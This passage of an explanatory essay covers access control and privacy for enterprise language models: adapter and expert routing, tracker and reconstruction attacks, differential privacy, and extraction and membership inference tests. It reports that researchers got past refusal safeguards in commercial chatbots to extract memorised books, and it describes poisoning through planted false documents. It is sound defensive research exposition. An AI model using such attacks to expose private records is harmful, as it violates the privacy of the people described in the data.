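The advantage over fine-tuning is less certain. On preprints, the model fine-tuned on everything did worse than the untouched public model, which suggests that the fine-tuning went badly. OpenAI's service required training data in pairs of prompt and completion, so the researchers trained the model to predict the next sentence instead of training it on running text. They also could not train with differential privacy through that service, so they used the unprotected model instead, arguing that a differentially private one could do no better.

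Tiwari and colleagues expect companies to need both methods. They think retrieval suits specific questions, while training is better for learning a writing style, unfamiliar terminology or the combined lessons of a large body of text. Long inputs also take more computation to process, and some models handle retrieved text badly unless developers fine-tune them to use it. This suggests that the pump maker should keep pressure limits and salaries in retrieved documents, since they are single facts that an employee can look up. The company could train on its old design reports if it wants the assistant to write like its engineers, and it would need experts for that.

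A company that combines fine-tuning with retrieval has to enforce permissions on both. Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues (2025) warn in *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* that fine-tuning on internal data can leak it to unauthorised users, and that adding retrieval makes the risk worse.

### FlexOlmo and data that owners will not share

The designs so far assume that one company holds all the data. *FLEXOLMO* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) describes a model, built mainly at the Allen Institute for AI, that lets several organisations each train an expert on their own premises and hand over only the weights. The model is much larger than those of Tiwari and colleagues, with 37 billion weights, of which about 20 billion are active at a time.

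Experts trained in isolation tend to diverge and then work badly together. To prevent this, every data owner starts with the same public model of 7 billion weights and builds a small model with two experts, a frozen copy of the public one and a trainable one. Training on the private data changes only the trainable expert, so it learns to work with the public expert, and through it with experts it was not trained with. In a test with four experts, the average score fell from 46.7 to 38.8 without this step.

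The router, which serves as the gate, would normally need training on everyone's data together, but Shi and colleagues build it from separate pieces. Each owner supplies a vector r_i that summarises the kind of text its expert handles, and adjusts the vector while training that expert. To merge the experts, the developers stack these vectors into a table. When the model processes a piece of text, represented by a vector x, it computes the product r_i · x for each expert, runs the four experts with the highest values, and averages their outputs, weighted by those four values rescaled to sum to one. To remove an owner's data, the developers delete that owner's expert and its row of the table.

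Adding seven such experts to the public one raised the average score over 31 tasks from 42.4 to 52.4. The best existing method of merging separately trained models reached 47.6. The paper's abstract reports a 41% gain over the public model, but these averages give about 24%. Much of the gain came from a few subjects, including mathematics, where the score rose from 8.2 to 48.5. Removing the news expert hurt the model's news writing but barely affected unrelated tasks.

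Keeping the data apart seems to reduce performance only modestly, at least for broad subjects such as mathematics and code. With four experts, FlexOlmo averaged 47.8 on 24 tasks. A conventional model trained on all the same data together scored 51.5 but used twice as much computation. With equal computation, and therefore half the data, the conventional model scored 46.3. However, the "closed" datasets were stand-ins that the researchers assembled from material they could obtain, and results might differ with real company files.

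An optional step slightly weakens the guarantee of removal. Owners may train a classifier on their private data to pick out similar public texts, and the developers then tune the whole router on those texts. If an owner later withdraws, the router's remaining rows still reflect the texts that owner picked. Skipping the step lowered the average score only from 52.4 to 51.3, so anyone who needs complete removal can probably do without it.

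Shi and colleagues also tested whether someone could extract training data from an expert. They took the first 32 tokens of each of 10,000 documents in the mathematics set, generated ten continuations of each, and counted a document as extracted if any continuation was at least 90% similar to the original. The public model, which had not trained on that data, reproduced 0.1% of the documents, apparently because some text is predictable. A separate model trained on the mathematics data reproduced 1.6%, and the merged model 0.7%. Shi and colleagues consider these rates a likely upper limit for their datasets, because the mathematics set was the smallest and the expert had trained on it three times.

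A publisher of mathematics exercises may accept a loss of 1.6%, but for the pump maker that would be sixteen of every thousand disciplinary letters. Shi and colleagues advise owners of private or sensitive data to train their experts with differential privacy before contributing them. Putting the personnel files in their own expert lets the company decide who may query it, but does not stop the expert from memorising the files.

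### Adapters tied to permissions

Other groups have adapted the idea to companies that want to fine-tune an existing model cheaply. In *Permissioned LLMs*, Jayaraman, Marathe and colleagues (2025) define a security domain as a set of records that require the same credentials, and train adapters on these domains. The surrounding system authenticates the user, works out which domains they may access, and attaches that list to every question. The user cannot alter the list.

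They propose three ways of serving users who have permission for several domains. Activate trains one adapter per domain and switches on those the user may use. Merge combines the permitted adapters into one. Union trains an adapter on the combined data of several domains, which avoids combining adapters afterwards but again requires more adapters as the number of domain combinations grows.

Jayaraman and colleagues call an answer "relevant" if the model used only its general weights and those tied to the user's permitted domains, and they count access control as correct if every answer to every user is relevant. An auditor can check this from the design. To check that the software behaves this way, they measure "access advantage", the average gap between how well the model handles a domain's questions with permissions for that domain and with permissions for unrelated ones. If the assistant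 predicts personnel letters just as well for an engineer as for a personnel officer, the separation has failed or never had any effect. They tested the approach on two models of 7 and 8 billion weights, and the published version covers five public datasets.

*AC-LoRA*, presented at the same 2025 conference, stores each adapter with a numerical summary of the documents it was trained on. For each question, the system picks the permitted adapters whose documents are most similar to the question and weights them by that similarity. This resembles Tiwari and colleagues' gate, applied to corporate chatbots.

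Combining adapters is still the weak point. In *PermDoRA*, Sivaramakrishnan, Kombaiah Seetha and colleagues (2026) tested whether a more careful geometric way of averaging adapters would stop them from interfering with one another, and found no consistent improvement over plain averaging. The test was not very sensitive, since the merged models answered about 1% of the questions correctly, or fewer, under either method. The researchers also caution that their system is a way of combining modules, not strictly isolating them. As evidence, they cite an above-chance score on an audit measure from Jayaraman and colleagues, who instead treat a high score as a sign of good separation. Jayaraman and colleagues' interpretation makes more sense for access control, because a model should behave differently when the personnel adapter is on.

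*Tokenized Key-Gated Adapter Routing* (Shaaban and Elmahallawy, 2026) describes a newer design that attaches adapters to policies instead of domains. An access token selects an adapter that reveals private information in full, masks personal details, or reveals information under a chosen level of differential privacy. This is more flexible than only granting or denying access. But if the masking adapter was trained on the details it is meant to hide, it does not satisfy non-interference, and its protection depends on how reliably it hides them.

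### Where the separation runs out

All of these designs need data that divides into domains. *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that separating privileged knowledge cleanly from a model's shared abilities is nearly impossible without damaging the model, and proposes steering the model's internal activity instead. This objection is convincing for a model already trained on all its data together, but weaker for designs that never mix the data, where FlexOlmo's scores suggest the damage can be small.

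Real permissions, however, are more complicated than those in the experiments. A review of a failed project that also criticises a named engineer might be open only to the engineer's manager, the project leader and the personnel department. Under Jayaraman and colleagues' definition, the review needs its own domain. A company with thousands of such combinations would need thousands of domains, many with too few documents to train anything useful. Retrieval works much better for such permissions because it checks each document separately.

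The same fact can also appear in documents from different domains. If a project budget lists the engineers' salaries, the project expert can learn them, and any employee allowed to use that expert may obtain them. Non-interference still holds, because the budget's label allowed those employees to read it. Deleting the personnel expert would not remove the salaries from the project expert. The guarantee applies to documents, so it depends on how well they are labeled, as Wutschitz and colleagues acknowledge.

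Someone who copies the weights can bypass the gate and switch on the personnel expert, so the company still has to label the weights. It can give each expert's file the label of the data it was trained on, which applies the high-water mark to one part of the model at a time. This restricts the engineer far less than before, because the other parts remain available. With retrieval, the weights hold no secrets to steal, but the documents still need protection.

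Non-interference also sets no standard for the quality of the data a user may read. An employee who writes a false pressure limit into a project file corrupts only that project's expert, so the damage reaches fewer people than it would in an ordinary model. Wutschitz and colleagues suggest giving documents a second label for integrity, so that a user could restrict the assistant to sources above a chosen standard. They also note that an attacker could give a victim access to a false document once the system is in use, when training-time defences would no longer catch it. Showing users which documents an answer came from would help somewhat, if they check. Separation gives no protection to data that everyone shares, so a false limit in the product manuals would still reach every employee.

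## The case that labels on data are the wrong instrument

The fact that the pump maker's plant will close does not appear in any single project schedule, so no schedule's label records it. Critics of classification think such cases are typical, because labels describe a system's inputs, while disclosure depends on what someone can conclude from its outputs.

Computer scientists worked out this argument in the 1970s, before modern machine learning, when they studied statistical databases. These databases are designed to provide information about groups of people while concealing facts about individuals. A hospital, for example, might let administrators count the patients with an illness but not see who they are.

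### The tracker attack

Suppose the pump maker lets every employee query a payroll database of 200 people for counts and totals. To protect individuals, the database rejects any query that covers fewer than five people. An engineer wants to know what a colleague earns. He knows that she is the only one of the testing department's ten staff who joined in 2019.

The database will not give a user the total pay of testing staff who joined in 2019, because only one person fits. The user asks instead for the total pay of the whole testing department, which is 612,000, and then for the total for testing staff who did not join in 2019, which is 545,000. Both groups are large enough, so the database returns both totals. The difference, 67,000, is that one person's salary.

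Denning, Denning and Schwartz (1979), in *The Tracker*, credit the original form of this attack to Jan Schlörer. The attacker splits the description C that fits one person into two parts, A (works in testing) and B (joined in 2019). The tracker T is everyone who fits A but not B, and

q(C) = q(A) − q(T)

where q is a total or a count. The engineer can check that his description fits only one person by asking for the counts, since 10 − 9 = 1.

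Raising the minimum group size does little to prevent this. Consider a database of n records that refuses questions about fewer than k people, or about more than n − k, since an attacker could subtract a very large group from the total. Denning and colleagues proved that any group T with between 2k and n − 2k members is a "general tracker", which works against everyone in the database. For a group C that is too small to ask about,

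q(C) = q(C or T) + q(C or not T) − q(T) − q(not T)

The first two terms count the members of C twice and everyone else once, so subtracting the total for everyone leaves the total for C. The paper's example is a college with 12 members, where T is the men. The result is $119,000 + $90,000 − $194,000 = $15,000, the salary of the only female professor of computer science.

Trackers are also easy to find. In a medical database that Schlörer studied, ten or fewer characteristics were enough to identify 98 of 100 randomly chosen records. Someone who knew ten such facts about a patient could find a tracker within 1,024 queries. Denning and colleagues concluded that a database cannot both give exact statistics for arbitrary groups and keep every record secret.

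Denning (1980), in *Secure Statistical Databases with Random Sample Queries*, applied this result to the usual security measures: access controls, identity checks, encryption, and flow controls that keep data at their allowed security levels. She judged that none of them deals successfully with the inference problem. *A Database System Prototype for Remote Access to Information*, which concerns federal statistical agencies, makes the same point about passwords and data classification schemes, which control direct access to data but not the analyses that people run on it.

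Under the high-water mark, totals computed from confidential salaries are confidential too, so the payroll database broke the rules by letting the engineer see them. But following that rule strictly would prevent the company from publishing any statistics about its staff. Once the company decides to release some totals, it needs to know which ones are safe. It can't determine this from the labels on the salaries, because each of the engineer's two totals was harmless without the other.

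### How accurate the answers can be

*Inference Controls for Statistical Databases* (Denning and Schlörer, 1983) divides the remedies into refusing some questions and adding noise to the data or the answers. A database can record past questions and refuse a new one if subtracting the answers would reveal one person's data, but checking every combination takes a lot of computation, and two colleagues could split the questions between them. If the database instead adds a fresh random error to each answer, an attacker can repeat the question and average the errors away. Denning proposed computing each answer from a random sample of the group, which could keep the typical error under 1% for groups of more than 667 people. She acknowledged that an attacker might still remove the sampling errors.

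Dinur and Nissim (2003), in *Revealing Information While Preserving Privacy*, worked out how much noise a database must add to its answers to protect privacy. They modelled the database as a list of n secret bits, such as a 1 for each employee with a warning letter and a 0 for everyone else. An attacker may name any group and ask how many ones it contains, and each answer is wrong by at most E.

Suppose first that the attacker has an answer for every possible group, and finds a list of ones and zeros that agrees with all the answers to within E. The true list also agrees with them to within E, so the two lists' counts for any group differ by at most 2E. One such group is the employees who have a letter in the true list but not in the attacker's. Its count is the size of the whole group in the true list and zero in the attacker's, so it has at most 2E members. By the same reasoning, at most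 2E employees have a letter only in the attacker's list, so the attacker is wrong about at most 4E people. With 1,000 employees and errors of up to 10, he is right about at least 960.

Nobody could ask about every possible group among 1,000 people, but Dinur and Nissim also found an attack that needs far fewer questions. It works when the errors in the answers are well below the square root of n, the number of people, or about 32 for 1,000 employees. Cynthia Dwork and Aaron Roth state the general lesson in a textbook quoted in *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks*: "Giving overly accurate answers to too many questions will inevitably destroy privacy."

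The theorem proves that judging each question separately is unsafe in general. It does not prove that an engineer could reconstruct the personnel files by talking to the assistant, because a language model does not give near-exact counts for whatever group a user names. How much a model reveals also depends on the program that trained it. Song, Ristenpart and Shmatikov showed in *Machine Learning Models that Remember Too Much* (2017) that a malicious supplier of training code could recover part of a customer's data from a finished model whose accuracy looked normal.

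### Differential privacy

Reconstruction attacks led directly to the definition of differential privacy in 2006. The definition compares what a computation would produce with one person's data and without it. Near and Darais (2023), in the draft of *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*, a NIST publication, put it as follows. Let D₁ and D₂ be datasets that differ only in the data of one person. A randomised computation M satisfies ε-differential privacy if, for every such pair and every set of outcomes S,

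Pr[M(D₁) ∈ S] / Pr[M(D₂) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε

The number ε (epsilon) sets how far the two probabilities may differ. At ε = 0.1 one may exceed the other by about 10%, and at ε = 1 it may be 2.7 times as large. At ε = 0 they must be equal, so the result cannot depend on anyone's data. Machine learning mostly uses a slightly weaker version with a second number, δ (delta), which permits a small excess over the limit:

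Pr[M(D₁) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D₂) ∈ S] + δ

To protect the payroll database, the company could cap every recorded salary at 200,000, so that no one person changes a total by more than that. It would then add random noise to each total, drawn from a Laplace distribution, with an average size of 200,000/ε. At ε = 1, the engineer's subtraction would be wrong by 300,000 on average, and he would learn almost nothing about a salary of 67,000. The total for the ten testing staff would also be useless to everyone else, but the total for all 200 employees, roughly 12 million, would typically be wrong by less than 2%. Gary Howarth, who co-wrote the NIST guidelines, said when NIST issued the final version in March 2025 that small groups stand out and so may need more noise.

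Differential privacy also accounts for repeated questions. The values of ε add up, so ten analyses at ε = 0.1 have a total ε of at most 1. Near and Darais call this total a privacy budget, and once it is used up, the payroll database has to stop answering questions.

The definition does not cover every inference about a person. If the published figures show that senior engineers earn about 70,000, anyone can guess a particular senior engineer's pay, and could have done so even if her pay had never been in the data. Near and Darais state that differential privacy does not prevent such inferences, and cite work showing that no method can prevent them all while keeping the statistics useful for science. The plant closure is similar. If forty schedules point to it, removing any one of them changes very little, so a differentially private model could still help the engineer infer it.

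### Training with clipped gradients and noise

Developers can apply the same idea to the training step that changes a model's weights. For each training example i, ordinary training computes a gradient gᵢ, the list of changes that would reduce the error on that example. An unusual disciplinary letter may have a very large gradient and so leave a recognisable trace. Differentially private training shortens, or "clips", every gradient that is longer than a limit C:

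clipped gᵢ = gᵢ · min(1, C / ‖gᵢ‖)

Here ‖gᵢ‖ is the gradient's length. With C = 1, a gradient of length 5 shrinks to a fifth of its size, while one of length 0.4 stays as it is. The program then adds up the clipped gradients of all B examples in the batch, adds random noise, and takes a step of size η:

w(new) = w(old) − (η / B) · (sum of clipped gradients + noise)

The noise follows a bell curve whose spread is a chosen multiple of C. Because of clipping, adding or removing one letter changes the sum by at most C, and the noise makes a change of that size hard to detect. Each step uses some of the privacy budget, so the developers set the number of steps and the amount of noise to keep the total within the chosen ε.

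After training, users can ask any number of questions without using more of the privacy budget, because every answer comes from weights that already satisfy the limit. The guarantee also holds against someone who copies the weights, whereas a copied modular model exposes whatever its restricted experts have memorised. The guarantee does not cover documents that the assistant retrieves later, since those were not part of the training data.

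### What an attacker can learn at a given ε

Suppose the engineer thinks there is a 50% chance that a certain warning letter was in the training data. By Bayes' rule, anything he observes about the model multiplies his odds by the ratio of the two probabilities in the definition, which is at most e^ε. He starts at even odds, so his certainty can rise to at most

e^ε / (1 + e^ε)

This limit is 73% at ε = 1 and 99.97% at ε = 8. If he had started out thinking the chance was one in a thousand, the limit would be 0.27% at ε = 1 and 75% at ε = 8. The looser definition with δ allows a small probability that he exceeds these limits.

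These figures are upper bounds that hold even against an attacker with unlimited computing power who knows every other record in the training set. Real attackers usually achieve much less. But a bound of 99.97% rules out almost nothing, so a company that chooses ε = 8 gives up much of the mathematical certainty that made differential privacy attractive and relies instead on experiments in which attacks failed.

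Specialists disagree about which values of ε are safe. Near and Darais report a consensus that ε ≤ 1 gives strong protection in most cases. Many deployments have used values between 1 and 20, and in experiments the higher ones did not always protect people. Wutschitz and colleagues take a similar view of the theory, but note that values of up to 10 have blocked concrete attacks in practice.

### Related records and shared secrets

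The guarantee weakens quickly when several records reveal the same thing. If a disciplinary case produced a warning letter, an appeal, the minutes of a meeting and two emails, removing each of the five records can multiply the probabilities by up to e^ε. For k related records, the limit on the ratio is therefore e^(kε), and δ grows too. The table shows the highest certainty an attacker can reach from a 50% start, ignoring δ.

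| ε for one record | One record | Five related records | Ten related records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 62.2% | 73.1% |
| 1 | 73.1% | 99.3% | Over 99.99% |
| 2 | 88.1% | Over 99.99% | Over 99.99% |
| 8 | 99.97% | Over 99.99% | Over 99.99% |

Developers can avoid some of this by treating all of one person's records as a single unit and clipping their combined influence. They then have to decide which person each record belongs to. The disciplinary file, for example, is about one engineer, but a manager wrote the letter and a personnel officer took the minutes.

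A secret that belongs to a group is harder still to protect. If thirty engineers write about an unannounced pump, protecting each engineer separately still leaves a secret with k = 30 contributors. Wutschitz and colleagues note that differential privacy assumes each item has a single contributor, usually its author, while a sensitivity label states who may read the item, however many people wrote about it. For the pump, the label is clearly the better fit. Removing duplicate passages before training helps, but it misses the same secret written in different words.

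The same arithmetic limits the effect of poisoning. If the assistant would give a dangerous pressure limit 0.1% of the time without a certain false page, then at ε = 1 it would give it at most 0.27% of the time with that page, again leaving δ aside. Ten false pages raise the possible factor from 2.7 to about 22,000, which is too large to limit anything, and an employee who can edit project files could write ten pages in an afternoon. The protection also applies equally to true and false information, so a correction that appears on only one page will have as little influence as a false claim that does.

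### Training as declassification

Wutschitz and colleagues describe how an organisation could combine differential privacy with labels. The pump maker would start from a public model and fine-tune it on the confidential files with an ε that someone in authority had approved. It would then declassify the new weights by marking them as public, while the files would stay confidential.

On this account, labels are still necessary. Developers use them to identify which files need protected training, and the company still needs a named person to approve the lower label on the weights. But the evidence for that approval has to come from how the developers trained the model, not from the labels.

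Howarth warned that there is no simple answer to how to balance privacy with usefulness, and that organisations must decide afresh each time they apply differential privacy. A company rule such as "approve any model with ε below 7" could approve a less private model and reject a more private one. Kulynych, in *Goodbye (ε,δ), hello μ!*, points out that a computation with ε = 6 can be less private than one with ε = 8. Each ε holds only for a particular δ, so two ε values are comparable only if their δ is the same. Near and Darais add that even identical ε and δ mean different things if one guarantee protects a single document and the other protects everything about a person.

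*Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning* (2025) recommends reporting one number, μ, in place of the pair. For an attacker, telling whether a record was in the data is then at least as hard as telling which of two bell curves a single draw came from, when the curves' centres are μ standard deviations apart. Using one number makes comparisons easier, but somebody still has to decide how large a μ is acceptable for disciplinary letters.

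The company will also want to retrain when new personnel files arrive, and each further use of the old files uses up more of their privacy budget. Once that budget is gone, the company must either train only on other people's files or accept a weaker privacy guarantee. Wutschitz and colleagues suggest using a smaller ε at first to leave room for later versions, but this makes even the first model less accurate.

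### The cost in accuracy

Clipping and noise remove useful information along with private details. *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy* (2025) gives the example of ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition. The best ordinary models classify about 90% of the pictures correctly, while a fully differentially private one reached 39.2% at ε = 8. Privacy protection probably accounts for only part of this gap, because the best ordinary models also learn from much more data. The same paper puts differentially private language models about five years behind ordinary ones.

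Google's VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter language model released in 2025, shows the current state of training with differential privacy. Google trained it from scratch at ε ≤ 2, which is fairly strict. But the guarantee covers each sequence of 1,024 tokens, not each person or fact, so it protects a phone number that appears in one sequence well and gives almost no protection to a rumour that appears in hundreds.

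The pump maker could do better than these comparisons suggest, because it does not have to train everything privately. Several groups have found that starting from a public model and adding noise only during fine-tuning preserves much more accuracy. The resulting assistant would be fluent and would have learned the general patterns in the company's files, but it could not reliably recall a fact stated in a single document, because the method suppresses that kind of learning. This is a further reason to supply single facts, such as a valve's pressure limit, by retrieval.

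### Sensitive categories in law and philosophy

Privacy law has a similar problem with labels. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives extra protection to data about health, religion, political opinions and several other subjects. In *Data Is What Data Does* (2024), the legal scholar Daniel Solove argues that such categories have become unworkable because organisations can infer sensitive facts from ordinary data. Shopping records may reveal a pregnancy, and a phone's location may reveal a religion. If the law treats all data that could support such inferences as sensitive, the category covers nearly all personal data, but if it ignores inference, companies can still learn the protected facts. Solove would base regulation on how organisations use data and the harm or risk that results.

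Solove's criticism is strongest against categories based on subject matter. It applies less directly to the US federal scheme, which already rates information by the harm its disclosure would cause. But an official assigns that rating to a type of information in advance, and Solove argues that the harm depends on what somebody later does with it.

Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, set out in a 2004 article and developed in *Privacy in Context* (2010), offers an explanation for this. In her account, privacy means that information flows according to the norms of the setting it came from. Judging a flow requires five facts: who the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind of information it is, and the terms on which it is shared.

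Suppose an engineer tells the personnel department about a heart condition in order to arrange lighter duties. A label can record that this is medical information and that only personnel officers may read it, but it does not record the terms on which he provided it. A personnel officer who asks the assistant to rank employees by their likely sick leave breaks those terms, despite having every permission the system checks for. Differential privacy does not represent the terms either. It limits how much his record can affect the model, regardless of the purpose of the question.

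Hannah Brown and colleagues applied this way of thinking to language models in *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (2022). They argue that private information in text has no clear boundaries. People can express a secret in countless ways, several people may repeat it, and whether a listener may hear it depends on the setting. Deleting names and account numbers therefore leaves most secrets in place. Shared secrets are also a problem for differential privacy, especially in conversation and correspondence. Wutschitz and colleagues, citing the paper, explain that the people who hold the data may not know which groups share what. Brown and colleagues conclude that developers should train language models on text that its writers intended for the public.

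### Rules for staff before a model exists

Defenders of classification can respond to that conclusion by pointing out that it requires a two-level classification scheme, since somebody has to sort text written for the public from everything else before training begins. The pump maker could apply this scheme immediately by training on the manuals and excluding the project and personnel files.

Defenders can also argue that organisations need rules that ordinary staff can apply before any model exists. An employee who saves a warning letter today knows that it could harm someone and that only a few people need to read it, but she doesn't know which models the company will train in three years, what people will ask them, or what ε the developers will choose. Nissenbaum's five questions would give a better answer about each use, but nobody can ask them about every possible use of several million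 files. A label can record the employee's judgement and attach a rule to it, for example that confidential files may enter a model only by retrieval or through differentially private training.

Differential privacy also needs ordinary access control on the raw data. Near and Darais warn that a breach of that data would completely nullify the privacy guarantee, since a thief who has the personnel files has no reason to query the model. The company must therefore decide who may open those files, and protect them accordingly, for as long as it keeps them.

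This reply is convincing for warning letters and salary tables, because the people who write them can see at once that they are sensitive. It is much less convincing for the project schedules, because an employee who saves one cannot tell that it will help reveal the closure.

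## Whether a trained model contains the records it learned from

The case for the high-water mark depends largely on whether a model contains the text of its training records. If the assistant learned only how warning letters are usually worded, the pump maker could reasonably let people use it who are not allowed to read the files.

Many copyright lawsuits centre on the same question. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) describes authors who call language models giant copy machines, and companies that reply that the models contain only "statistical correlations". Its experiments on 14 models and 200 books suggest that each side is right about some of the books.

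To investigate whether a trained model contains a record, researchers try to make the model output it, or look for signs in the model's predictions that the record was in the training data. Nobody can settle the question by reading the weights, because no single weight stands for a word or a sentence.

### How researchers test for extraction

The usual test starts from a passage known to be in the training data. The tester splits it into a 50-token prefix (about 38 words) and a suffix made up of the next 50 tokens. The model receives the prefix and continues it, always choosing the most probable next token. If the continuation matches the suffix exactly, the passage counts as extracted.

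This test misses a good deal, because chatbots normally choose at random among the more probable tokens, so the same prompt can produce different answers. Newer work therefore estimates the probability p that the model produces the whole suffix. If t₁ to t₅₀ are the suffix's tokens,

p = P(t₁ | prefix) × P(t₂ | prefix, t₁) × … × P(t₅₀ | prefix, t₁, …, t₄₉)

The tester can run the passage through the model once and multiply the probabilities it gives each correct token, instead of generating thousands of answers.

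A product of fifty probabilities is tiny unless nearly all of them are close to one. If each correct token had a 90% chance, the model would produce the full suffix only about 0.5% of the time. Cooper and colleagues count a passage as extracted when this probability, p, is at least 0.1%, which requires a geometric average of about 87% per token. Ordinary prose can continue in too many ways for a model to reach that level from the general patterns of English alone.

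They checked this with books published in 2025, after the tested models had finished training. In one novel, which gave about 62,000 test passages, only the copyright notice and some popular quotations passed the threshold. For every other passage, p was less than a trillionth of the threshold. They also tested Phi 4, whose developers did not train it on whole copyrighted books. The only passages it could complete from one such book were famous quotations, including lines from the King James Bible and from a 2004 speech by Barack Obama. It had probably learned these from other sources.

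The pump maker would have the same difficulty with standard wording. If the assistant completes a paragraph that appears in every warning letter, it has learned the template, which is not secret. The company needs to test the sentences that are unique to each letter.

Requiring an exact match is also too strict a test for secrecy, since a leaked warning letter with one word changed is just as damaging. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a passage from *The Great Gatsby* that one of Meta's early Llama models, with 13 billion weights, reproduces exactly about one time in seven. The usual test finds no match, because the most probable continuation differs slightly from the original. Counting just three nearly identical continuations raises the probability from 14% to 36%.

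Counting every near match is impractical because there are more than a trillion ways to alter at most two tokens in a fifty-token suffix. The 2026 method keeps the 20 or so most probable partial continuations at each step and adds up the probabilities of those that end close to the original, which can only underestimate the true probability. Even so, it raised the measured share of Wikipedia passages extractable from OLMo 2, a model with 32 billion weights, from 1.42% to 2.57%. Some passages with no chance of exact reproduction had a more than 85% chance of near reproduction.

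The test can also overstate or understate how much text can be extracted, depending on the prefix. The tester supplies the true opening of the record, whereas an engineer may know only the template and so obtain less. A short prefix, however, can miss memorised text. With prefixes of 50 tokens, Cooper and colleagues could extract about 12.5% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* from Llama 3.1, a later Meta model with 70 billion weights. With 800 tokens, they could extract nearly 80%. An insider who already has half of a letter may therefore be able to obtain the rest.

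### Fragments, then whole books

Nicholas Carlini and colleagues first showed in 2021 that a language model could output its training text word for word. In 2023, Milad Nasr and colleagues showed the same for ChatGPT, a finished product with safeguards. They had no access to OpenAI's training data, so they compared ChatGPT's output with a large body of text that OpenAI had probably used, and counted only exact matches of at least 50 tokens. The longest match was slightly over 4,000 characters, or roughly two pages, according to *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026).

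Most studies of this kind reported low averages over randomly chosen passages. Cooper and colleagues instead examined one book at a time. They tested open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, on books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 titles that several developers had used for training. For each book, they tested a new passage every ten characters (about 27,000 tests for *The Great Gatsby*) and calculated what share of the text lay inside at least one extracted suffix.

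The table shows results for two novels and three models trained on Books3. The lower threshold means that the model reproduces a passage at least once in 100 attempts, and the higher one means at least once in two.

| Model | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, p ≥ 1% | The same, p ≥ 50% | *Sandman Slim*, p ≥ 1% | The same, p ≥ 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (70 billion weights) | 90.9% | 43.3% | 0.38% | 0.12% |
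| Llama 1 (65 billion) | 25.5% | 4.4% | 0.27% | 0.10% |
| Pythia (12 billion) | 0.40% | 0.08% | 0.34% | 0.26% |

Llama 3.1 had memorised about 0.6% of random passages from Books3, but almost all of *Harry Potter* and Orwell's *1984*. Given the first six tokens of *Harry Potter*, it generated a nearly exact copy of the 304-page book. Most of the models had memorised little or nothing of most of the 200 books.

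Researchers do not fully understand why a model memorises one text and not another. Larger models usually memorise more, and text that appears in many places is more likely to be memorised, which helps explain why models can reproduce famous quotations. The developer's choices also matter. For *The Alchemist*, the extractable share was 49% in Llama 3.1 but only 4% and 6% in similarly sized models from DeepSeek and Alibaba.

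An average extraction rate is therefore a poor basis for a classification label. If the pump maker found that 0.6% of the passages in its personnel files were extractable, those passages could be stray sentences from hundreds of letters or the complete files of a few employees. Most letters should be safer than a bestseller because they are obscure, but a letter that several people quoted in emails, or that the company saved in six drafts, appears in the training data many times and may be easier to extract.

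Ahmed and colleagues extended this work to four commercial models in August and September 2025. They gave each model the opening of a book, asked it repeatedly to continue, and counted only blocks of at least 100 words that nearly matched the original. In the best runs, they recovered 95.8% of *Harry Potter* from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. They first had to get around safeguards in Claude and GPT-4.1. These runs cost about $120 with Claude and less than $3 with Gemini.

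These figures cannot be used to rank the models, because the researchers used different settings for each. Most of their runs on the thirteen books recovered 10% or less, and a novel published in July 2025, used as a control, yielded nothing. All four companies have since released newer models. The experiment does show that a chatbot that normally declines to recite a book may still have the book in its weights. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) likewise conclude in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* that safety training hides memorised text instead of removing it. OpenAI, however, told the US Copyright Office in 2023 that its models "do not store copies of the information that they learn from".

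Extraction rates also don't count paraphrases. GPT-4.1 scored zero for *A Game of Thrones* because it reproduced no long passage, but its answers described characters and scenes from the novel in different words. A novelist might mind this less than copying, but an employee would mind it just as much, because a paraphrase of a warning letter reveals the same private information.

### How membership inference works

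Training on a letter can also change the model's predictions too slightly for anyone to recover the text. In the simplest attack to detect this change, the attacker measures the model's loss on the letter, meaning its average error in predicting each next token, and guesses that the letter was in the training data if the loss is low. The guess is often wrong, because a letter made up of stock phrases is easy to predict whether or not the model trained on it.

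Reza Shokri and colleagues introduced a better method in 2017, in which the attacker trains shadow models that imitate the target model.

1. The attacker gathers records similar to the target's training data.
2. The attacker trains several shadow models, each on a different random selection of those records, and so knows exactly what each one has learned from.
3. The attacker compares how the shadow models respond to records they were trained on and to records they were not, and trains a classifier to tell the two kinds of response apart.
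4. The attacker applies the classifier to the target model's response to the record in question.

The likelihood-ratio test, which Carlini and colleagues published in 2022, makes the comparison separately for each record. To find out about one warning letter, the attacker trains many shadow models, about half of them with that letter and half without it. The attacker then measures the loss of each shadow model on the letter. The models trained with it give a range of losses with mean μ_in and spread σ_in, and those trained without it give a range with mean μ_out and spread σ_out. Finally, the attacker measures the target model's loss s on the letter and calculates

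Λ = N(s; μ_in, σ_in) / N(s; μ_out, σ_out)

where N is the height of the bell curve with that mean and spread. If Λ is well above 1, the letter was probably in the training data.

Suppose the shadow models trained with the letter have an average loss of 2.0, those trained without it average 2.6, and both groups have a spread of 0.3. If the assistant's loss is 2.1, then Λ is about 3.8, and an attacker who started at even odds would be 79% sure that the company had trained on the letter. A letter full of stock phrases would no longer cause a false alarm, because its loss would be low in both groups of shadow models. Differential privacy protects against this attack by capping how far any observation like the assistant's loss can shift the attacker's odds.

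### Why false alarms matter more than average accuracy

Suppose the personnel department has 10,000 letters on file and the company trained the assistant on 100 of them. One attack flags 60% of the letters used in training and 20% of the others. It flags 60 letters correctly and 1,980 wrongly, so a flagged letter has only about a 3% chance of having been in the training data. A second attack flags 5% of the letters used in training and 0.01% of the others. It flags five letters correctly and about one wrongly.

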